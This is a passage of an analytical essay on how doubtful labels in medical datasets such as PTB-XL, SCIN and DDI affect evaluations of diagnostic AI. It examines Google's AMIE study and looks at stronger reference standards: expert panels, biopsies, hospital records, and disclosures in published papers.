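The researchers acknowledge that the stories are invented, and that "there is no guarantee that they reflect the true case history". This should matter little for the blood tests, because the actor's patient is fictional and the specialists made up the results to match the disease in the script. It matters more for a real photograph, which shows whatever the contributor actually had. If the script says eczema and the photograph shows ringworm, doctors who read the photograph more accurately will be more misled about the scripted disease.

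### AMIE against the physicians

AMIE was more accurate than the physicians overall, whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis or up to ten (p < 0.001). When they analyzed each type of image separately, its lead was statistically significant only for the documents. AMIE also did better on average on both ECGs and skin photographs, but those differences could have been due to chance.

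The researchers suggest that the smaller samples may explain this, and 35 cases is very few. Suppose AMIE and the physician did equally well on 25 of the 35 ECGs, and only one of them was right on each of the other ten. AMIE would have to be right on nine of those ten, a lead of about 23 percentage points, for a simple paired test to show a significant difference. The study's own statistical model uses more of the data and is probably more sensitive, but it could still miss a moderate difference.

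Wrong labels could also have hidden a real lead for AMIE. If AMIE were truly right in 70% of cases and the physicians in 50%, and 30% of the labels were wrong in ways that neither matched, their scores would be 49% and 35%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. This may be why AMIE's lead was clearest on the documents, the only cases where the specialists had built the right answer into the material. But the documents were also the easiest cases for both AMIE and the physicians, and reading a blood test is a different skill from reading an ECG, so AMIE may have had less of an advantage on ECGs.

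Scores that count up to ten diagnoses also favour longer lists. In the paper's three example pairs of consultations, AMIE listed ten diagnoses each time, while the physicians listed three, three and five. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy don't have this problem, because everyone had to list at least three.

One of those pairs shows how much can depend on the script and the actor. A 39-year-old man has had chest pain for a week, and the correct answer is costochondritis, a painful inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone. It doesn't show up on an ECG, so the tracing was presumably one that PTB-XL labels as normal. AMIE called the tracing normal and ranked costochondritis first. The physician saw enlarged T waves, suspected a heart attack, ranked costochondritis fourth and sent the patient to the emergency department.

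AMIE was right and the physician was wrong, according to the study's scoring. But the physician's reading deserves a second look if the researchers chose this tracing because someone had hesitated to call it normal. The actor also gave AMIE and the physician different symptoms. He told AMIE that he wasn't short of breath and that pressing on the spot made the pain worse, which suggests the pain came from the cartilage. He told the physician that he had some difficulty breathing and was sweating a little, which makes a heart attack more likely, and he didn't mention the tenderness. The two consultations in a pair were therefore not always the same test, though one example can't show how often they differed.

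### Automated tests with invented histories

The researchers also ran tests without actors or physicians. One copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash played the patient, AMIE played the doctor, and another copy of Gemini, which was given the correct answer, graded the result. The paper describes selecting low-confidence cases only for the comparison with physicians, so the scores from the two parts of the study are not comparable.

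The simulated patients needed personal details to give in conversation. SCIN and PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection of clinic photographs, included facts about each patient. For PTB-XL, the researchers used only the patient's age and sex, and had Gemini search the web and invent plausible symptoms, medical history and risk factors to fit the labelled condition. Filling in missing information this way is called imputation.

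The story leaves out the name of the diagnosis, but someone who knows the diagnosis can still give it away. Suppose PTB-XL wrongly labels a healthy person's tracing "inferior infarction". Gemini might then invent a heavy smoker with high cholesterol who had an hour of crushing chest pain last year. Say that the tracing, read correctly, favours "no infarction" by 3 to 1, while the story favours infarction by 12 to 1. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are:

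infarction : no infarction = (1 × 12) : (3 × 1) = 4 : 1

A doctor or AI system that weighs the evidence perfectly will answer "infarction", and the scoring program will mark this correct. If a system relies on the tracing instead, the program will mark it wrong. The story looks like independent evidence about the patient, but it comes from the label and repeats its mistake.

This is an inference from how the tests worked, and the study didn't measure the effect. Giving AMIE the conversation without the tracing would test it. If AMIE scored nearly as well, the story would be revealing the answer. The researchers instead compared images alone with images plus conversation. Conversation improved accuracy on all four sources of cases, and they concluded that taking a history is crucial. That is surely true in medicine, but for PTB-XL some of the improvement may come from hints that Gemini put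 into the story. The comparison also can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of AMIE's running notes, which only the version with conversation used.

The researchers checked that accuracy held up when they varied the simulated patients' personality, demographics and background. This check can't rule out the problem either, because another model screened the changes to keep each patient's details consistent with the condition.

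### Why AMIE scored 28% on PTB-XL

The table gives the share of automated tests in which the correct answer was among AMIE's first one, three or ten diagnoses. The "plain Gemini" column gives results for the same model holding the same kind of conversation without AMIE's running notes.

| Source of cases | Plain Gemini, top-1 | AMIE, top-1 | AMIE, top-3 | AMIE, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
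| PAD-UFES-20 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SCIN | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| PTB-XL | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The quality of the answers is only one possible explanation for this order. The documents contain clues to a known answer, some of the answers in PAD-UFES-20 come from biopsies, and those in SCIN and PTB-XL are mostly opinions. But PAD-UFES-20 also covers far fewer conditions than SCIN, which makes guessing easier, and the PTB-XL score has at least four possible explanations.

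One explanation is that Gemini was bad at reading ECGs. The researchers partly accept this, and note that the task was harder because they gave the model pictures of the tracings instead of the original signals. When they trained a version of Gemini further on medical data, its accuracy on ECGs improved significantly. That seems to support the explanation, but the extra training included ECG-QA, whose answers come from PTB-XL's labels. The model may therefore partly have learned the labellers' habits. AMIE itself used the original model, without the extra training. Saab and Freyberg also report that early tests with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggest AMIE could do better. If a newer model scores higher against the same labels without having learned from them, the old model was at least part of the problem.

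AMIE also had to name a diagnosis without a list of options, and a chatbot built to advise patients might well answer "angina" where PTB-XL has a category for ST/T changes. The marking program allowed for synonyms, but these two terms mean different things. Some PTB-XL diagnoses hardly come up in conversation. Left anterior fascicular block, the most common conduction disturbance in the dataset, usually causes no symptoms, so even a story written to fit it would give AMIE few clues.

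Many tracings have several valid labels. If a patient has both a thickened heart and an old infarction, and the marking program accepts only the infarction as correct, AMIE loses top-1 credit for putting the thickened heart first. In a third of the PTB-XL tests, AMIE listed the expected answer but didn't put it first. Multiple valid labels could explain this, but so could AMIE reading the tracings poorly and listing many possible diagnoses.

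Finally, the labels may be wrong or ambiguous. The known error rates are far too low to explain a score of 28%. Ambiguity could lower the score much more than errors do, but nobody has measured it for these tracings.

Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Weak ECG reading | Give cardiologists the same pictures and conversations, and mark their answers the same way |
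| Open-ended answers | Let AMIE choose from PTB-XL's list of diagnoses |
| Several valid labels | Accept any diagnosis stored with the tracing |
| Doubtful labels | Have several cardiologists reread the tracings without seeing the labels, then mark AMIE against their answers |

The first experiment would probably be the most informative. If cardiologists scored 85%, Gemini's reading would be the main problem. If they scored 40%, AMIE's 28% would be much less concerning, and the other three experiments could show whether the format or the labels were responsible for the low scores.

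### Conclusions that survive doubtful labels

The comparison with physicians is more reliable than any single accuracy figure. AMIE and the physicians were given the same scenarios and scored against the same answers, so a wrong label would usually lower both scores. Wrong labels would favour AMIE only if it tended to make the same mistakes as the labellers. This seems fairly unlikely because the researchers did not train the final system further on either dataset. However, both datasets are public, so Gemini's original training data may have included them.

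It is therefore reasonably safe to say that AMIE was better than these physicians at finding the scripted diagnosis by text chat across the 105 scenarios taken together. The study doesn't establish that AMIE is better than physicians at diagnosing from ECGs or skin photographs. It also doesn't establish that they are equally good, because a difference that isn't statistically significant in 35 cases may still be large.

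The specialists' ratings depend less on the labels. They rated AMIE above the physicians on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures. A wrong label can't affect whether a doctor asked good questions or explained things clearly. To judge how accurately an image was read, the specialists looked at it themselves, which amounts to a fresh opinion. They preferred AMIE's readings in all three fields, including cardiology. But they also had the scenario's correct answer, so a doubtful label could have influenced how they judged interpretations and diagnoses.

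The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers concede that AMIE's style may have identified it, and in one of the printed chats AMIE tells the patient that "as an AI" it can't provide referrals, so a specialist who read that line knew they were rating AMIE. This could have raised or lowered the ratings.

There is some evidence that AMIE used the images. Its accuracy was higher when specialists judged that it had used the image properly in its reasoning, and lower when the image was poor. The same was true of the physicians. The researchers take this as confirmation that the images mattered, but the support is moderate because cases with clear images may have been easier in other ways too. A test with the images removed would have been more convincing.

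The absolute scores are the least reliable results. AMIE's 54% on SCIN and 28% on PTB-XL measure agreement with the labels, and the invented patient histories may have raised the PTB-XL score. The two scores also can't show that AMIE is better at diagnosing skin conditions than heart conditions, because the labels, the possible answers and the source of the histories all differ.

Google has since adapted AMIE for video calls, again testing it with simulated patients (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). It has also tested AMIE in a real primary care clinic (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Real patients have their own histories, so nobody can write the symptoms to fit a label. But someone still has to decide what each patient had, and if that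 decision is one doctor's opinion at the end of the visit, many of the same problems return.

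## Reference standards stronger than a reader's opinion

The simplest way to improve on one doctor's opinion is to ask several doctors, as long as they read each record separately before comparing answers. A panel can correct one reader's slips and habits, but its members still see only the tracing or photograph. Biopsies and hospital records add evidence about the patient, but each introduces new problems.

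### Panels that read separately

*Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* describes how CODE Test, the public set of 827 ECGs, got its answer key. Two certified cardiologists independently chose findings from a fixed list for each tracing. If they agreed, their shared answer became the label. If they disagreed, a senior specialist looked at both answers and decided. The two cardiologists agreed well before the specialist stepped in:

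| Finding | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block (a blocked signal path to the left lower chamber) | 0.964 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.955 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.902 |
| Sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise normal rhythm) | 0.844 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.831 |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 0.741 |

When residents and a medical student were among the readers, disagreements about fibrillation far outnumbered agreements. Two cardiologists had an agreement score of 0.831 for fibrillation, which suggests that inexperience caused much of the disagreement. First-degree block still has the lowest agreement, which fits its sharp cutoff.

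In this protocol, both cardiologists saw the same computer measurements of each tracing, so a wrong measurement could have misled them both. The specialist also knew what the other two had said and may have deferred to one of them. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* describes stricter blinding. Its 17 panels of three experts did not see the answers from the AI system or the technicians, or know why the researchers had picked each strip. However, the AI system had already marked the position of each heartbeat on the strips, though the experts could correct the marks.

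Other panels discuss their disagreements. For *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*, a collection of heart rhythms recorded during surgery, a full committee settled 45 of the 482 cases (9.3%). The reported kappa of 0.930 is less impressive than it looks because it compares the first annotations with the final labels, and the first annotation presumably became the final label whenever nobody objected.

Discussion helps when one reader has spotted something the others missed, but it also lets the most senior or confident reader's opinion prevail. Keeping the original opinions with the final label would let others check for this and score AI against the distribution of labels.

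Having a panel reread PTB-XL's test fold looks feasible. At one minute per tracing, two cardiologists could each read all 2,200 or so tracings in about 37 hours. A broader effort to relabel PTB-XL with a modern vocabulary was already under way in 2024, according to Strodthoff's *Open Science to Foster Progress in Automatic ECG Analysis*. He argues that the SCP-ECG codes go back to the 1970s and don't match current diagnostic criteria. He also wants dataset makers to publish the exact criteria behind each label, such as the heart rate that counts as fast, because otherwise two datasets can use the same term for different conditions.

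### Biopsies

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a public dataset in which every growth had a biopsy. It contains 656 photographs taken at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. The researchers started with growths on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), then for each one looked for a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, the same sex and a similar age. A dermatologist and a skin pathologist classified the biopsy results as benign or malignant, using extra laboratory tests for borderline cases.

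Three other dermatologists then judged from the photographs alone whether each growth was malignant. The table shows how many of the cancers their majority vote caught:

| Skin | Cancers in the dataset | Caught, all diseases | Caught, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (types I and II) | 49 | 72% | 93% |
| Dark (types V and VI) | 48 | 59% | 62% |

An answer key based on these votes would have listed about 14 cancers on light skin and 20 on dark skin as harmless. A system that found every cancer would have been marked wrong on all of them, and more often for the dark-skinned patients, so the labels alone could have made it look biased.

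The size of the skin-tone gap is uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0000088 for the difference between 72% and 59%, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 50 cancers in each group. A simple comparison of the two percentages with groups that size gives a p-value of about 0.2. The gap for common diseases is larger and more convincing (p = 0.0096). The researchers also say they are not making claims about dermatologists in general.

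Three existing AI systems did much worse on DDI than on their original test sets, with AUROCs falling from 0.88–0.94 to 0.56–0.67. Stronger labels can't account for all of this drop, because DDI also includes rarer diseases and more ambiguous growths. In addition, the system trained on HAM10000 had seen only magnified images in training, while DDI contains ordinary photographs. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds that skin tone has a small effect on AI accuracy in DDI, and raises the question of whether differences in the mix of diseases matter more when systems move to new clinics.

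Doctors rarely biopsy a growth that is obviously harmless, so a dataset of biopsied growths such as DDI has a high proportion of ambiguous ones and a far higher share of cancers than SCIN. Of DDI's 656 images, 171 (26%) show cancers.

This selection can make a system look much worse than it would be in a clinic. Suppose a clinic sees 900 harmless growths and biopsies the 110 most worrying. A system correctly labels 60% of those 110 and 95% of the other 790 as harmless. Its specificity across all 900 growths is about 91%, but a test on only the biopsied growths would give 60%. The selection can also hide mistakes. If the doctors and the system both classify the same melanoma as harmless, nobody biopsies it, so it never enters the dataset.

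Biopsy isn't a realistic reference standard for most of SCIN, because doctors seldom biopsy rashes. A dataset limited to biopsied rashes would consist mainly of unusual, severe or persistent ones. A pathologist's reading of a growth is still an opinion, but it is based on tissue that the photograph doesn't show, so it is the better standard for skin cancer.

### Diagnoses from hospital records

For ECGs, the nearest equivalent to a biopsy is often the hospital's final diagnosis. Strodthoff, who helped to create PTB-XL, calls the absence of clinical ground truth the "most glaring shortfall" of public ECG datasets. He proposes linking tracings to patients' discharge diagnoses. MIMIC-IV-ECG makes this possible. It contains about 800,000 tracings from 160,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and a companion database, MIMIC-IV, holds their anonymised medical records.

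Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp (2023), in *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool*, had already built such a link by matching the time of each tracing to an emergency visit or hospital stay and copying the diagnosis codes from that visit or stay to the tracing. An emergency visit has up to nine codes and a hospital stay up to 39. When a patient had both, the researchers used the codes from the hospital stay, which they considered more complete and precise.

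A hypothetical patient arrives with chest pain and has an ECG ten minutes later. Over the next four days, blood tests and an X-ray of his arteries confirm a heart attack, and his doctors also find diabetes. The ECG from his arrival gets codes for both conditions, even if the doctor who first read it thought it was normal.

The researchers dropped rare codes, which left 1,076. They trained a neural network on tracings from the emergency department and tested it on 4,204 other patients, using only the first tracing from each visit. For 253 codes, they could be statistically confident that the AUROC was above 0.8. Of these, 81 were for heart conditions and 172 for other things, including liver disease, alcohol dependence and traffic accidents.

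These scores should be interpreted carefully. In the case of traffic accidents, a chest injury can change an ECG, but the network may also have learned that accident victims tend to be younger or have healthier hearts than other emergency patients. Strodthoff and colleagues acknowledge that age, other illnesses and treatments could explain some of their results.

They also warn that the coding process is prone to bias, and that a discharge diagnosis may have nothing to do with the patient's condition at the time of the ECG. If someone catches pneumonia on the fifth day in hospital, the tracing from the first day gets a pneumonia code. Codes can be missing as well. The researchers tested the same network on CODE Test, where the labels came from cardiologists:

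| Finding | AUROC against discharge codes | AUROC against cardiologists' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.791 | 0.957 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.849 | 0.985 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.908 | 0.970 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.976 | 0.999 |

The network probably did better on CODE Test partly because it is easier to distinguish six findings than hundreds. For the slow and fast rhythms, the researchers also suspect that codes are missing, because hospitals mainly record important, lasting conditions. A patient whose heart was racing on arrival may be coded for pneumonia but not for the fast pulse. A cardiologist's reading is therefore the better reference standard for a finding plainly visible on the tracing.

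Other diagnoses may leave little or no trace on an ECG. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* tested a network on 566 diagnoses at two American medical centres. Only 78 (14%) reached an AUROC above 0.8 at the first centre and above 0.75 at the second. For the other 488, the network may have been weak, or the ECG may not contain the information needed for the diagnosis. AUROC alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

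High scores can also be ambiguous. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* tested five ECG models, each built to detect a particular heart problem, on tracings from 233,689 people. The models' outputs were linked about as strongly, or more strongly, to many other heart and circulation diseases as to the intended one. A model that scores well on aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, may mostly be detecting heart disease in general.

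A later paper, *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025), suggests that the choice of reference standard affects which system looks best. It compared eight pre-trained ECG models on 26 tasks. ECGFounder was among the top three on cardiologists' labels for adults, but did relatively poorly on discharge diagnoses. ECG-CPC, which the researchers trained themselves, did well on both. The change in ranking shows that a lead on PTB-XL may not carry over to predicting a hospital's discharge diagnoses. It doesn't show that the cardiologists' labels were wrong, because the tasks also differ in their patients, hospitals and range of diagnoses.

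Researchers can avoid some of the problems with codes by using a measurement instead. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, linked ECGs from 45,878 MIMIC-IV patients to echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). They tested EchoNext-Mini, a public model for detecting damaged valves, weak pumping and similar problems. Its AUROC for any such disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on its own test set. Its lowest AUROC was 0.679, for a thickened wall of the main pumping chamber. PTB-XL has many labels for this condition, but they are based on readings of the ECG, not on a scan.

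Even these labels had gaps. If a field in the scan's record was blank, the researchers counted the condition as absent, as the model's makers had done. The severity field for aortic stenosis was filled in for only 11.5% of scans. When the researchers used other measurements to fill the gap, they found 278 more patients with the disease, about 12% of everyone they eventually counted as having it. The patients were also a selected group, since all of them had a scan within a year of the ECG, and 47% had some form of structural heart disease.

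### The case for keeping public datasets

PTB-XL and SCIN are still worth using despite these alternatives. A private hospital dataset may have better labels, but outsiders can't check them or repeat the test. Strodthoff notes that the early results on detecting anaemia, diabetes and cirrhosis from an ECG all came from closed datasets, so other researchers could not easily replicate or extend them. He adds that PTB-XL's fixed folds and recommended measures allow direct comparisons.

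In the EchoNext-Mini study, Otabor and colleagues ran the model on its public test set before trying it on new patients. They got exactly the published AUROC for ten of its 12 outputs, so they could be fairly sure that the lower scores on MIMIC-IV did not come from a mistake in their own setup.

A public dataset gives every system the same cases and the same wrong labels, so comparisons between systems may be sound even when their individual scores are wrong. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two yes/no classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one noisy label for each of many cases instead of a majority vote on fewer cases.

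For example, suppose system A is right and system B is wrong on 5% of cases, and the reverse is true on 3%, so A's true accuracy is two percentage points higher. We can pay for 3,000 readings, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of the case or what other readers say.

| Plan | Cases | Wrong labels | A's expected lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per case | 3,000 | 10% | 1.6 points | 0.52 points |
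| Majority of three readings | 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.9 points | 0.89 points |

The single readings shrink A's lead more than the majority votes do, but their larger sample more than offsets this. The expected lead is about 3.1 standard errors with single readings and 2.1 with majority votes. The majority votes would still be better for measuring A's accuracy, because fewer of their labels are wrong.

The comparison can rank two systems wrongly if one repeats more of the labellers' mistakes than the other. This is how the networks trained on dermatologists' opinions scored higher than those trained on biopsy results. Adding more cases labelled the same way would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

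Comparisons can also fail when the score for a rare label depends on a few tracings, which has already changed rankings on PTB-XL, or when two papers use different thresholds or exclude different cases. Public data can end up in a system's training material. Two of the eight models that Al-Masud and colleagues tested had PTB-XL tracings in their pre-training data. Those two were pre-trained on the signals without the diagnoses, which is less worrying than training on both, but it could still have given them an advantage over the other models.

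It would be sensible to keep the public datasets for routine comparisons, have a panel reread the test cases, and then check any important claim against biopsies, scans or hospital diagnoses.

### What papers should disclose

Reporting guidelines already cover much of what readers need to know. The STARD checklist, distributed by the EQUATOR Network, calls for a table comparing the test's results with the reference standard's, and for accuracy figures with a measure of their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items specific to AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

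Guidelines for medical imaging are more specific about labels. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, found that 13 of 16 documents included requirements about the reference standard or the annotation process. The 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaces the term "ground truth" with "reference standard". It requires authors to report the labellers' qualifications and training, how much they disagreed with one another, and how consistent each was across repeated readings. Another guideline, RIDGE, requires authors to describe how disagreements were resolved.

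Authors have often ignored such requirements. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* checked 186 studies of AI for cancer diagnosis in 2021. Only 25% defined their reference standard or used a standard set of definitions, and 3% explained why they had chosen it. But half the studies used a strong standard, such as pathology or follow-up, so poor reporting doesn't always mean poor labels.

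For PTB-XL and SCIN, a short paragraph would be enough. It should include:

- **The version of the dataset.** *RAG-TRACE* names PTB-XL version 1.0.3. Zhou and colleagues give a total of 21,837 tracings, which matches the original release.
- **The threshold for a positive label.** For PTB-XL, this is the lowest likelihood value that counts as a diagnosis. For SCIN, authors should say whether they used only the condition with the highest weight or the whole list.
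- **The test fold.** Authors should also say whether the system trained on other parts of the same dataset, and list the test cases if they made their own split.
- **The number of readers per case.** For SCIN, authors should say how many of the test cases had three readers and how many had one. For PTB-XL, they should say whether anyone reread the tracings.
- **The excluded cases, with reasons.** *RAG-TRACE* used 21,375 of the 21,799 tracings, so a reader can see that 424 are missing. For SCIN, authors should say how many dermatologists had to consider a case gradable.
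- **Separate scores for certain and doubtful labels.** A PTB-XL paper could report results for diagnoses with a likelihood value of 100 and for those below it. A SCIN paper could separate the cases where all three dermatologists considered the photograph gradable from those where they were split.
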